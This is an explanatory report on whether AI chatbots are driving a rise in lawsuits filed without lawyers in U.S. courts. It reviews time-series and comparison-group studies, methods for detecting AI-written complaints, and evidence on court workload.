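AI's role in some individual suits is fairly clear. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, believed that universities had rejected his son because of his race. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, and none took the case. In early 2025 he and his son used AI to draft complaints against four universities. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, calls AI "a game changer" for people like him. Without it he might have given up, although a determined, well-educated plaintiff might have managed with a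 law library. Nobody has asked a representative sample of plaintiffs what they would have done without AI, so researchers have to infer its effect from patterns in the total number of suits.

### A steeper slope instead of a jump

Cohen-Sasson examined the timing with an interrupted time-series test. This method fits a straight line to the data before some event, extends the line past the event, and measures how the later data depart from it. In its simplest form, the model is:

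*share = b₀ + b₁·t + b₂·After + b₃·After·(t − t₀)*

Here *t* is the quarter, *t₀* is the quarter of the event, and *After* is 0 before the event and 1 afterward. The coefficient *b₁* measures the trend before the event, *b₂* measures any sudden jump at the event, and *b₃* measures any lasting change in the trend.

The estimated jump at ChatGPT's release was 1.09 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant. If there were no real jump, ordinary variation between quarters would produce an estimate at least this large about 17% of the time. The change in slope was much clearer. The share rose by only 0.08 points a year before the release and by about 3 points a year afterward, which is a difference of 0.73 points a quarter. By the end of FY2025, the modeled share was about eight points above the old trend line. Adding a control for the COVID-19 pandemic barely changed the slope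 estimate.

One would expect a gradual rise if AI were responsible, because few people had used ChatGPT in its first months and it takes time for people to hear that a chatbot can draft a complaint. A change in the law or in how clerks record cases would more likely have produced a jump.

But the test used only one break date, November 2022, which Cohen-Sasson chose in advance because ChatGPT came out that month. If the real turning point had come a year earlier or later, the model would probably still have shown a steeper slope after that date. The share in the case database had already risen from 12.5% in FY2021 to 14.1% in FY2022, which ended two months before ChatGPT's release. That rise only returned the share to its FY2019 level, so it may have been a recovery from the pandemic. The test is good evidence that the old pattern ended, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of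 another cause that grew over the same years.

A separate analysis asked whether the mix of cases had changed. If more suits came from districts or categories in which self-representation is common, the national share would rise even if nobody's behavior changed within them. The raw shares imply that the odds of a plaintiff being self-represented rose by about 60%. After Cohen-Sasson adjusted for district and type of case, the increase was 36%. So a changed mix explains some of the rise, but most of it happened within the same kinds of cases in the same places. (AI could also be responsible for part of the change in the mix, if it leads more people to bring civil rights suits.)

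### More plaintiffs, almost everywhere

The increase is confined to people who start lawsuits. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year before AI to 3,896 in FY2025. Cases with no lawyer on either side rose from 775 to 1,081.

Shah and Levy take this as a sign that people are bringing cases they would not otherwise have brought, since only the plaintiff decides whether to sue. If AI were persuading many people to do without lawyers, self-represented defendants should have become more common too, because a chatbot can draft an answer to a complaint as easily as the complaint itself. Instead, they became less common. This comparison covers a fairly small group, however, because defendants in federal court are often companies, which generally have to appear through a lawyer.

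The rise is also spread across the country. In all but six states, self-represented filings in FY2025 exceeded the highest yearly count from FY2005 to FY2022, and only 14 of the 94 districts were below their earlier peak. This rules out local causes, such as a new self-help center or one unusually welcoming courthouse. But it doesn't show that AI is the cause, because a recession or a change of president would also affect nearly every state.

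### Simple and complex cases

If AI mainly makes drafting easier, self-representation should rise most where drafting is the main obstacle. Shah and Levy tested this by splitting 86 nature-of-suit codes into two groups by their self-represented share before AI, with about half of the cases in each group. The "simple" group contains the 48 codes with higher shares, including civil rights (51% self-represented), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The "complex" group contains the other 38, including insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). After 2022, the self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. Moving the boundary between the groups up or down did not change this result.

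These labels are somewhat misleading, because the split depends on how often people used to sue without a lawyer, not on how hard the law is. Antitrust and racketeering suits count as "simple", while ordinary wage claims count as "complex". The boundary falls between consumer credit, at 9.2%, and applications for naturalization, at 9.0%.

Shah and Levy checked whether the groups differ in other ways. Courts publish fill-in complaint forms for the kinds of suits that make up 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones. And 30% of the complex cases are requests for a judge to review a decision by an agency or another court, compared with 6% of the simple ones. Someone bringing a review case has to find a legal error in an existing record rather than describe what happened. The split therefore reflects differences in drafting, though imperfectly.

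A more serious problem is that the test is partly circular. Suppose that self-represented suits grew by 80% in every category, for reasons unrelated to drafting, while represented suits stayed the same. If 30% of the suits in a category were self-represented at the start, that share would rise by about 14 percentage points. If only 5% were, it would rise by less than 4. On a graph, the first share would rise steeply and the second would look nearly flat, although the number of self-represented suits had grown at the same rate in both categories.

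Shah and Levy report self-represented docket entries per court and per case for 54 districts. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the number of cases per court, which by the second quarter of 2025 had risen by about 88% in the simple group and 80% in the complex group. Vermont's immigration suits, which belong to the complex group, could account for up to half of that group's growth if Vermont is one of the 54 districts. Even then, the other complex suits by self-represented people would have added around 40%. We therefore can't conclude that AI has left complex litigation untouched.

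Cohen-Sasson's figures are a better test because they use the courts' standard categories and do not sort them by their earlier shares. The largest increase was in the miscellaneous statutory category, from 11.23% to 19.51%. Civil rights rose from 28.16% to 35.60%, and real property, torts, tax and contract cases rose by between 3 and 7 points. The share hardly changed in intellectual property (up 0.14 points) and labor (up 0.61). It fell by 2.31 points in Social Security cases and 3.73 points in immigration cases.

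Growth was not proportional across categories. Civil rights started with a much higher share than the miscellaneous category but grew less, and intellectual property did not grow meaningfully. Patents and copyrights are also where one would expect a chatbot to help a layperson least. Immigration's share fell, which is further evidence that immigration is not driving the national rise.

Private data also show growth in employment suits filed without lawyers. According to New England Biz Law Update (2026), the analytics company Lex Machina found that self-represented plaintiffs filed over 16% of federal employment suits in 2025, up from under 10% in 2021. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted a 49% rise in self-represented employment suits in 2025. Both companies sell services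 to firms that face such suits, but their figures are consistent with the official ones.

### Debt, layoffs and politics

Georgetown Law argues that economic hardship explains the increase at least as well as AI does. Filings began to rise in 2021, two years before most people had heard of ChatGPT. American households' debts grew to $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who cannot pay their credit card bills cannot afford a lawyer. Self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession, by 42% between 2008 and 2012 in Shah and Levy's own data. Tashea makes the same argument to Law360 Pulse in such similar words that it is safer to treat the two as one critique, though he cites a smaller increase of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013.

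There is a precedent, but the recent rise is larger and came in a much stronger economy. Unemployment reached 10% in 2009 but stayed below 5% throughout FY2025, so layoffs are unlikely to explain much of the rise outside employment cases. Rising debt mostly leads to people being sued, usually in state court. If hardship were the main cause of the rise in federal court, we would expect more defendants without lawyers, but there were fewer. Hardship could still lead more people to sue lenders, credit bureaus or debt collectors, which would fit the growth in real property and consumer cases.

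Georgetown Law also suggests that the simple and complex groups may differ because plaintiffs in the first are poorer, since patent holders and owners of securities can afford lawyers. This doesn't fit the full list of case codes. Before AI, patent and securities cases made up about 6% of the complex group, while Social Security benefit cases, which often involve poor and disabled people, made up about 20%. If hardship were pushing people to sue without lawyers, the self-represented share of Social Security cases should have risen, but it fell.

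The political explanation is stronger for FY2025. After President Trump took office in January 2025, federal agencies did less to enforce the law on behalf of individuals. By October, according to Georgetown Law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost 70% of its lawyers. People who might once have relied on an agency may now have to sue on their own. A staff attorney at the federal court in Minnesota told The New York Times that filings from people outside prison rose by 50% starting around March 2025. The official tables for Minnesota show a similar increase in self-represented cases, from 314 in FY2024 to 443 in FY2025.

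Politics can explain only part of the increase, because much of it came before the change of president. The number of cases was already about 8,270 above the pre-AI average in FY2024, and it rose to 18,280 above that average in FY2025. Both new policies and better, more widely used chatbots contributed to the additional 10,000 cases in FY2025, but national totals cannot show how much was due to each. The two may also reinforce each other, because a person with a new grievance against an employer or an agency is more likely to act on it if drafting a complaint is easy.

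Together, these patterns make AI the most likely main cause of the growth through FY2024. The evidence for FY2025 is weaker, but it is still good because the same kinds of plaintiffs and cases account for the rise.

### A comparison with prisoners

The first study with a comparison group, *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026), appeared in November 2026. All three researchers work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI. They used prisoners as the comparison group because prisoners rarely have access to chatbots. They measured how much the self-represented share rose among non-prisoner cases in 89 districts, then subtracted the change among prisoner petitions in the same districts. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in how clerks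 record representation.

By FY2025 the non-prisoner share had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoner share. The gap had already been shifting slightly in this direction before AI, and adjusting for that trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points, which is still about half of the original 11% share.

Prisoners are an imperfect comparison, though. More than nine in ten prisoner petitions already came from people without lawyers, so that share had little room to rise. In the official tables, it fell from 91.6% in FY2023 to 89.6% in FY2025, partly because lawyers filed more petitions of the kind that surged in Massachusetts. The estimate subtracts the prisoners' change from the non-prisoners' change, so this fall makes it larger. In national totals, the non-prisoner share rose by 5.4 points over those two years and the gap between the groups changed by 7.4 points, so about a quarter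 of the apparent effect came from the fall among prisoners. Immigration detention may therefore have inflated this result more than it inflated the simple counts.

Prisoners are also shielded from most of the other possible causes. They do not lose jobs to layoffs or fall behind on a mortgage, and few of them would have turned to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A rise in hardship outside prison would therefore widen the gap between the two groups, just as AI would. A more decisive comparison would need people who face the same economy and government but differ in their access to chatbots. Such people are hard to find outside prison, where almost anyone can use a chatbot for free.

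## How researchers tell that AI wrote a complaint

Researchers look for traces of AI in the text of complaints, because court databases do not record how complaints are drafted. Three studies did this in 2026, each with a different method, and all found a sharp rise in AI text after 2022. Their estimates of how common it is now differ widely, partly because they examined different courts and groups of plaintiffs.

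### Testing 1,600 complaints with Pangram

Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text. They chose it because it did best in a comparison of four detectors. It wrongly flagged almost no human writing and missed 0.5% to 3.8% of AI writing, depending on the AI model and the threshold. As Georgetown Law points out, the comparison did not include legal documents, so Pangram's error rates may not apply to complaints.

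Shah and Levy sampled 200 federal complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026. For each one, they picked a random day, then a random civil case from that day, and took the first document on the docket. They kept the document if its description included "complaint" or "petition", it had at least 500 characters of text, and the case was not a prisoner's. They then removed the header that the courts' electronic system adds and ran the whole complaint through Pangram. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated it.

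Even under this rule, which is about as lenient as possible, Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. Almost nobody could have written those complaints with a chatbot, so false alarms appear to be rare.

| Complaints filed in | Flagged | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
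| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 7.0% to 15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

The last column shows how much uncertainty comes from testing a sample instead of every complaint. It uses the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook formula when a share is close to zero. For a share *p* among *n* complaints, the two limits are:

*(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

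Here *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. For 2026, *p* is 0.18 and *n* is 200. The part before the ± sign is 0.1896, the part after it is 0.0541, and the divisor is 1.0192. The limits are therefore 0.1355/1.0192 and 0.2437/1.0192, or about 13% and 24%.

An error rate of 0.7% would produce one or two false alarms in 200 complaints, which could explain both hits in 2023 but not the 36 in 2026. The increase between 2025 and 2026 is probably real too, although the two intervals overlap slightly. If the true share had stayed the same, a gap of 7.5 points would appear by chance only about 3% of the time.

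### What the 18% refers to

The estimate that 18% of complaints contain AI-generated text comes from a sample that mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people without lawyers. Gizmodo wrongly reported it as the share of self-represented filings. The Decoder correctly referred to complaints in general, but rounded the figure up to one in five.

Shah and Levy do not give separate rates for self-represented plaintiffs and lawyers, and the two could differ widely. If 20 of the 200 complaints from 2026 came from self-represented plaintiffs, at least 16 of the 36 complaints that Pangram flagged would have to come from lawyers. If Pangram flagged all 20 self-represented complaints, the rate would be 100% for that group and 9% for lawyers, compared with 18% overall.

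Shah and Levy could not easily run the test on self-represented complaints alone because their source, CourtListener's free RECAP archive, has relatively few of them. The federal courts charge for access to case files, and RECAP depends on people who install a browser extension and share what they download. These people are mostly lawyers, journalists and legal researchers. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share for all federal complaints is above 18%.

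Shah and Levy could think of only one reason the bias might run in the other direction, which is that chatbots might encourage users to upload their complaints. They tried several popular AI tools and couldn't get any of them to do this.

The shortage of self-represented complaints also weakens the check on false alarms. If 80 of the 800 older complaints were self-represented and Pangram flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate for that group could still be as high as 4.6%. This matters because researchers have found, as Georgetown Law notes, that AI detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers, some of whom sue without a lawyer. But even a 4.6% rate would be too low to explain the rise since 2023.

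Georgetown Law's other objection is that detectors miss a lot of AI text. In one study, paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. That study tested DetectGPT, an older detector, so its results are weak evidence about Pangram, but detectors in general do miss some AI text. The 18% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### A score for writing style

Cohen-Sasson looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, which avoids the problem of mixed groups. The sample has 12,842 of their complaints from FY2018 to FY2025, all in civil rights cases or the miscellaneous statutory category. Instead of using a commercial detector, whose workings outsiders cannot fully inspect, Cohen-Sasson built a score from three features of the text:

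- Sentence length. AI models tend to write sentences of similar length, so a low standard deviation counts as a sign of AI.
- Typical AI words. Some words appear much more often in AI-generated writing than elsewhere, and a high density of them counts as a sign of AI.
- Varied vocabulary. AI text tends to repeat words less. The measure takes a short stretch of text, such as 50 words, divides the number of different words by the total, then moves along the document and averages the results.

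The third measure is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The landlord took the sofa and the landlord took the bed" has six different words out of 11, a ratio of 0.55. A chatbot would probably write "the landlord removed the sofa and bed", which has six different words out of seven, or 0.86.

Cohen-Sasson ranked all the complaints on each of the three features and combined the ranks into a score. He flagged a complaint as AI-drafted if its score was above 2.25, equivalent to an average rank at the 75th percentile. The paper describes the score as an average, but a cutoff of 2.25 makes sense only if the score is the sum of three ranks between 0 and 1. A complaint with ranks of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 scores 2.30 and gets a flag. Two strong signs of AI are not always enough, because a complaint with ranks of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 scores only 2.20.

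Some people wrote this way before chatbots existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints that exceeded the cutoff before ChatGPT's release. The net increase was 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints, 4.3 points among those on a court's fill-in form, and 9.8 points for both kinds together.

The gap between the two kinds is what one would expect if AI use caused it. A form has its own printed text and small boxes, so a chatbot's prose makes up less of the document. People who use forms may still ask a chatbot what to put in the boxes, which is why Cohen-Sasson calls the forms only a "quasi-control" group.

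These figures are averages from ChatGPT's release to September 2025, so they are not directly comparable with Pangram's 18% for early 2026. Pangram flagged 30 of 600 complaints, or 5%, in its samples from 2023 to 2025. The higher figure for freely written complaints by self-represented litigants is consistent with lawyers using AI less, although differences in method could explain some of the gap.

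### Four checks on the score

Because nobody knows which of these plaintiffs really used AI, Cohen-Sasson could not measure the score's error rate directly, and ran four indirect checks.

One check compared the share of flagged complaints in each quarter with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users and with Google searches for "AI". Both correlations were 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two series always rise and fall together. This is weak evidence, because almost anything that grew steadily over those 11 or 12 quarters, such as household debt, would correlate about as well.

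Another check was to measure the three features separately. Among freely written complaints, variation in sentence length fell by 5.8%, the density of AI-typical words rose by 5.8%, and the vocabulary measure rose by 1.0%. All three changes were in the expected direction and too consistent to be chance. The average changes are small, as they would be if most complaints did not change and a minority changed a lot.

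In the most convincing check, Cohen-Sasson tested whether the three features appear together in the same complaints. If the features were unrelated and each complaint had a one-in-four chance of passing the threshold for each, 1.6% of complaints would pass all three (¼ × ¼ × ¼). Before ChatGPT, 2.08% did, 1.33 times as many as expected. Afterward, 8.31% did, 2.6 times as many as expected from how common each feature had become. A single tool that produces all three features would make them cluster like this. A general drift in how people write could make each feature more common, but would not easily make them appear together this often.

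In the last check, the net increase was 15.4 points with a looser cutoff of 2.00 and 10.3 points with a stricter one of 2.50, so the finding does not depend on the exact cutoff.

The score is much less reliable for a single complaint than for the total. Among closed cases with freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 406 and left 1,911 unflagged, so it flagged about 17.5%. If 13.9 percentage points of that are the net increase, the other 3.6 points are complaints that would probably have exceeded the cutoff anyway. So about one in five flagged complaints may have nothing to do with AI. This also makes comparisons between flagged and unflagged complaints less reliable, including Cohen-Sasson's finding that judges dismiss flagged ones more often.

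### Calibrating detectors on invented citations

In November 2026, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its RegLab published *Detection Objection*, a study of state courts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, legal documents are unusually hard for AI detectors because they use a narrower vocabulary than ordinary writing and repeat the same boilerplate, which gives detectors less information. Commercial detectors also may not have been trained on legal writing.

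One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on how the researchers configured it. Someone could therefore choose a setting that made AI use in the courts look either rare or nearly universal.

To choose between detector settings, researchers need legal documents that they know came from AI. The Stanford team found them in a database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept since April 2025, which lists cases where judges accused someone of citing fictitious decisions or admonished them for it. A person who cites an invented case has almost certainly used a chatbot. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), the team used nearly 1,000 such filings. It combined them with controls into a benchmark called PhantomDocket. In the team's tests on this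 material, Pangram and another detector, EditLens, failed to detect the AI text automatically or needed extensive tuning.

The team also developed a method called ScoreMix, which estimates how many new filings resemble the ones with fictitious citations more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why having both groups helps. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the known AI filings, 2% of the pre-ChatGPT filings, and 30% of this year's complaints. If a share *x* of this year's complaints came from AI, then 0.80*x* + 0.02(1 − *x*) = 0.30, so *x* is about 36%. A stricter setting would lower all three percentages, but the estimate of *x* should stay about the same.

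Using this method, the study found signs of AI in more than a third of Santa Clara complaints in 2026, up from near zero in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports the same result for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases. The study covered four state courts and was the first to try to detect AI-written complaints in state trial courts.

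Focal News reports that signs of AI appeared in 19% of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara in 2024 and in 72% in 2026. Among complaints by lawyers, the share was about a third. This supports Shah and Levy's guess that self-represented people use AI more, and therefore that 18% is too low for federal complaints as a whole. The 72% can't be assumed to hold in federal court, because Santa Clara County contains much of Silicon Valley and its courts differ from federal courts in their rules and in the people who use them.

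The only federal figure for the region comes from Cohen-Sasson, who flagged 14.9% of freely written complaints in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. That was the lowest rate of any circuit named in the paper. The highest was 33.3%, in the Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado and Utah. AI use is unlikely to be lowest around Silicon Valley, so some of this variation probably reflects local differences in how people write complaints. Still, the Ninth Circuit figure covers roughly the same period as Santa Clara's 19% in 2024, before the jump to 72%, and is fairly close to it.

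Stanford HAI describes its estimates as conservative. The known AI filings are those in which nobody checked whether the cited cases existed. A complaint will look less like these filings if the plaintiff rewrites the chatbot's draft and checks the citations, so a detector may miss it. A detector could also overcount. If most of the filings with fictitious citations came from self-represented people, it might learn to recognize their style instead of the chatbot's. A good set of controls would prevent this, and the near-zero result for 2022 suggests that it isn't a major problem.

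### Edited drafts and accusations against individuals

All three methods look for AI wording, so they can't detect other kinds of help from a chatbot. Someone may use one to learn that Section 1983 covers their eviction, to find the right court, or to decide that the case is worth bringing. If they then write every sentence themselves, no detector could find the AI's role. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor who worked on the state-court study, told Focal News that many self-represented people use AI in place of an internet search or a visit to the library.

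Drafts that someone else has edited are also easy to miss. A petition like the one in the Vermont immigration guide, which a chatbot drafted and a lawyer revised, might pass as human-written. If a plaintiff writes an account in Spanish and a chatbot translates it into English, a detector may or may not flag the translation. AI would have supplied the English wording, but not the facts or the decision to sue.

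Detection is also likely to get worse. The Stanford researchers, quoted by KQED, warn that it will become harder "as language models are trained to mimic human text and style". Lists of AI-typical words go out of date as chatbots change. People may also pick up phrases from chatbots, and researchers could then no longer use complaints from before 2023 to measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing.

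These weaknesses matter most when someone uses a detector against a particular person. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), which summarizes reporting by 404 Media, describes a criminal voting case in Texas. Justice Department lawyers ran the defense's filings through Pangram and told the federal court that the case had become "defense by ChatGPT". One of the defense lawyers said he and his colleague had used AI because they were short of time after she had a medical emergency, but he rejected the label. Some of the filings had already disclosed that AI helped prepare them, so the detector added little. It also could not show whether the arguments were good. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who was not involved in the state-court study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality".

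A detector also can't show whether the person would have sued without AI, but its results can be roughly compared with filing counts. By Cohen-Sasson's figures, self-represented plaintiffs filed more suits per quarter after ChatGPT's release than the old average, and the excess made up about 35% of their suits in that period. The style score flags a net 9.8% of their complaints in the two categories it covers. Even if none of those people would have sued without AI, they would explain less than a third of the growth. The rest must come from AI use that the score misses or from causes other than AI. A rate like Santa Clara's 72% would be high enough for AI to account for all of the growth, but it would be equally consistent with most of those plaintiffs suing anyway.

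## Whether the new suits are overloading the courts

Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented suits were producing more than two and a half times as many docket entries per court as before ChatGPT. But they also found that cases take no longer to resolve, and some judges say AI has made self-represented people's filings easier to deal with.

### From the clerk's office to a written order

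Staff in the clerk's office handle a new complaint first, opening the docket, assigning a judge and checking whether the plaintiff has paid the fee or applied for a waiver. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure don't let them reject a paper just because its format is wrong. In a suit with more than one plaintiff in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the clerk warned one woman that she had to pay or apply for a waiver. Over a month later she had done neither, so the court dismissed her from the case. Its order added that she had not signed the complaint either. The court had to do this work for someone who had apparently done nothing except be listed as a plaintiff.

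If the plaintiff asks for a fee waiver, a judge usually screens the complaint before the defendant has to respond. The defendant usually hasn't appeared by then, so nobody else will point out the complaint's flaws. The federal district court in Nebraska screened a complaint that a man who was not in prison filed in May 2025 against a judge and a psychiatric hospital. The court had to consider whether it had jurisdiction and whether the complaint contained the "short and plain" statement of the claim that Rule 8 of the federal rules requires.

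District judges share this work with law clerks and magistrate judges. The clerks, who are lawyers on the judge's staff, typically read the papers, research the law and draft the order. A district judge can also refer the case to a magistrate judge, whom the district's judges appoint for an eight-year term. The magistrate judge can only recommend dismissing the case, unless both sides have agreed to let him or her decide all of it. The plaintiff has 14 days to object to a recommendation, and the district judge must then look afresh at whatever the plaintiff disputes, so two judges may read the same complaint.

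One Colorado suit from 2025 had taken up the time of five judges by July 2026, mainly over whether the complaint was clear and short enough. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing the plaintiff's second amended complaint because it broke Rule 8. The district judge agreed, and refused to accept a third amended complaint because it had the same defect. The plaintiff appealed, and a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2026) ruled on the appeal in July.

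Judges have to read all these papers closely because they have a duty to construe them liberally. In *Strege v. Minnesota Supreme Court* (2025), a federal judge dismissed a complaint only after "close review" found no valid claim, "even when liberally construed". In the same order, the judge also had to deal with a fee-waiver application and a request to file electronically. Every motion needs a ruling, and an appeals court may later want to know the judge's reasons.

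Excessive length alone rarely ends a case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota called another man's complaint "neither short nor plain" but said it would have let him amend it if that had been the only problem. But judges do not have to guess what a litigant meant or invent claims that the papers don't clearly raise.

### More cases, and more entries in each

Shah and Levy measured how much activity these cases create by matching 46 million docket entries to individual cases and counting each case's entries in the first 180 days after filing. The entries came from the 54 districts, out of 94, that publish complete docket feeds. Those districts handle about 80% of self-represented cases not brought by prisoners.

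| | Before AI | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| – in simple case types | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| – in complex case types | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Entries per represented case | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |
| Self-represented entries per court, simple types | 802 | 2,234 | +179% |
| Self-represented entries per court, complex types | 227 | 413 | +82% |

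In the latest quarter that Shah and Levy could fully observe, self-represented entries per court were up 158% for simple and complex types together. The average increase from late 2022 to mid-2025 was lower, at 64%, because most of the growth came in 2025.

The 158% is easy to misread. MIT Technology Review reported that the number of filings "within those cases" more than doubled, which could suggest that each case now has twice as much paper. In fact the total per court is the number of cases multiplied by the entries in each:

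*2.58 ≈ 1.87 (cases) × 1.38 (entries per case)*

The total number of entries rose by 158%. Growth in the number of cases alone would have raised it by 87%, and growth in entries per case alone by 38%. The remaining 33 percentage points arise because the additional cases also have more entries each.

Simple case types, those in which many people already sued without a lawyer, account for almost nine-tenths of the additional entries. In complex types, the number of entries per case hardly changed, so the increase came from more cases. If Vermont is one of the 54 districts, its immigration suits may have held down the average number of entries per complex case, because some of those suits end as soon as the agency acts on the application.

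Represented cases also gained entries. Shah and Levy think lawyers are using AI too, which is plausible, but a change in court procedure could also have added entries to both kinds of case. If self-represented cases had grown at the same rate as represented ones, they would have reached about 20.9 entries each. So only about 2.4 of the 6.4 entries added per self-represented case are specific to people without lawyers.

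Lawyers also file so many more cases than people suing alone that their smaller increase per case may add up to more paperwork. The case database has roughly 178,000 represented cases for FY2025, and 4.3 extra entries in each would total about 760,000. Self-represented suits would have added about 600,000, including entries from the growth in the number of these suits. These are rough estimates, since they apply averages from one quarter in 54 districts to the whole country for a year. But they suggest that if AI is adding paperwork to litigation, law firms are responsible for at least as much of the increase as people suing alone.

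Docket entries are only a rough measure of work. A one-line notice that the plaintiff has a new address counts the same as a motion with 200 pages of exhibits. The court's own orders count too, so one hopeless motion can produce four entries: the motion, the response, the reply and the ruling. Some entries, such as proof that the defendant received the complaint, usually need no decision from a judge. If a court started ordering every self-represented plaintiff to disclose AI use, each of their cases would gain an entry even if no plaintiff had become more active.

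The count could also understate the burden, because it doesn't include the length of entries. Strom describes a self-represented plaintiff's appeal brief that would count as one entry but was 456 pages long, most of them motions he had already filed in the district court.

### Why cases are not taking longer

If courts were falling behind, cases would probably take longer, as Levy warned they might. This is hard to test because recent cases that are still pending have no outcome to count, which creates a bias called right-censoring.

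Shah and Levy illustrate the problem with an imaginary court where half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18, so the true average is 12. Suppose the data end on December 31, 2025. All the cases filed in January 2023 have ended by then, and they took 12 months on average. Of the cases filed in March 2025, only the 6-month ones have ended, so the average for that month is 6. The court appears to have become twice as fast, although its cases take as long as they did before.

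Their solution is to give every case the same amount of time. They keep only cases filed at least 180 days before the data end, and then calculate:

*share resolved = cases that ended within 180 days ÷ all the cases they kept*

In the imaginary court, counting six months as 180 days, this share is 50% for both groups, which correctly shows no change.

The share of self-represented cases resolved within 180 days was about the same in FY2023 to FY2025 as in FY2015 to FY2019. The comparison uses pre-pandemic years because the share dipped during the pandemic and then recovered. Windows of 90 and 365 days gave similar results. Represented cases did not slow down either, so there is no sign that the new suits were delaying other people's cases.

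The share of cases closed within six months held steady while the number filed nearly doubled, so courts were closing nearly twice as many cases in that time. Shah and Levy's outcome counts are consistent with this. The number of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 2,000 a quarter before AI to over 4,000 by the second quarter of 2025. This is good evidence that courts were coping at that point.

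Judges still have more open cases to manage at once. The average number of open cases equals the number of new cases per year multiplied by the average number of years a case lasts (Little's law). If every case still lasted a year, the near doubling of self-represented filings would eventually nearly double the number of open self-represented cases.

The 180-day window also misses some kinds of delay, because a case that will take 30 months looks the same after six months as one that will take 18. The 365-day window would catch more of these delays, but it leaves out all the cases filed in 2025, when docket activity rose most. The 90-day window includes more recent suits, but none filed after early October 2025.

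Two opposite changes could also cancel out. More suits might be ending early because they are weak, while the rest wait longer for an overworked judge. This is less likely because the longer waits would show up in the represented cases, which don't include the added weak suits. Shah and Levy also want to test whether AI has shortened the time between filings, which would allow a case to contain more filings without lasting longer.

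### Why some judges expect an overload

The main reason to worry is that the number of judges does not grow with the number of suits. Congress sets the number of district judgeships and last expanded it comprehensively in 1990. The Judicial Conference can approve more magistrate judges, but Congress has to pay for them. Shah and Levy compare the courts to Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023, many of them AI-generated, and temporarily stopped accepting any. Unlike a magazine, which can also hire more editors, federal courts cannot stop accepting suits or add judges at will.

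They fear an arms race in which each side uses AI to file more because the other side does, so that a dispute takes more of the judge's attention without getting closer to a resolution. The rise in docket entries in represented cases is consistent with this, but it does not show that lawyers were responding to the other side's filings. They also warn that federal agencies could face a backlog of suits, because suits have become easier for plaintiffs to file but not easier for agencies to answer.

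That second warning has less support. Shah and Levy say self-represented suits increased most in civil rights, immigration and benefits cases, which disproportionately have federal defendants. But many civil rights suits are against local officials or private companies, and Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share fell in both immigration and Social Security cases. In Vermont, however, a single agency did face a thousand suits a year.

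Arbel expects overload to harm litigants in a less visible way. He argues that as suits become cheaper, courts receive more of them, with longer filings in each, and that judges and legislatures respond by adjusting what he calls "legal thermostats". They might demand stronger evidence, raise the standard of proof or treat more injuries as too small for a court to consider. These changes reduce the workload but also shrink people's rights, so litigants who finally get into court could find that the law offers them less than it used to.

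There is some precedent for this in *Twombly*, where the Supreme Court justified its stricter standard for complaints partly by the expense of discovery. If Arbel is right, stable case times are not very reassuring, because judges could be keeping them stable by becoming stricter as filings rise. A better test would be whether judges now treat similar complaints more harshly. Nobody has run that test, although the share of self-represented cases that judges dismiss has barely changed.

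### Fifty filings from one plaintiff

The best-known example of overload is the case of Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesotan who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. The Decoder, summarizing The New York Times, reports that his first complaint was handwritten and asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction.

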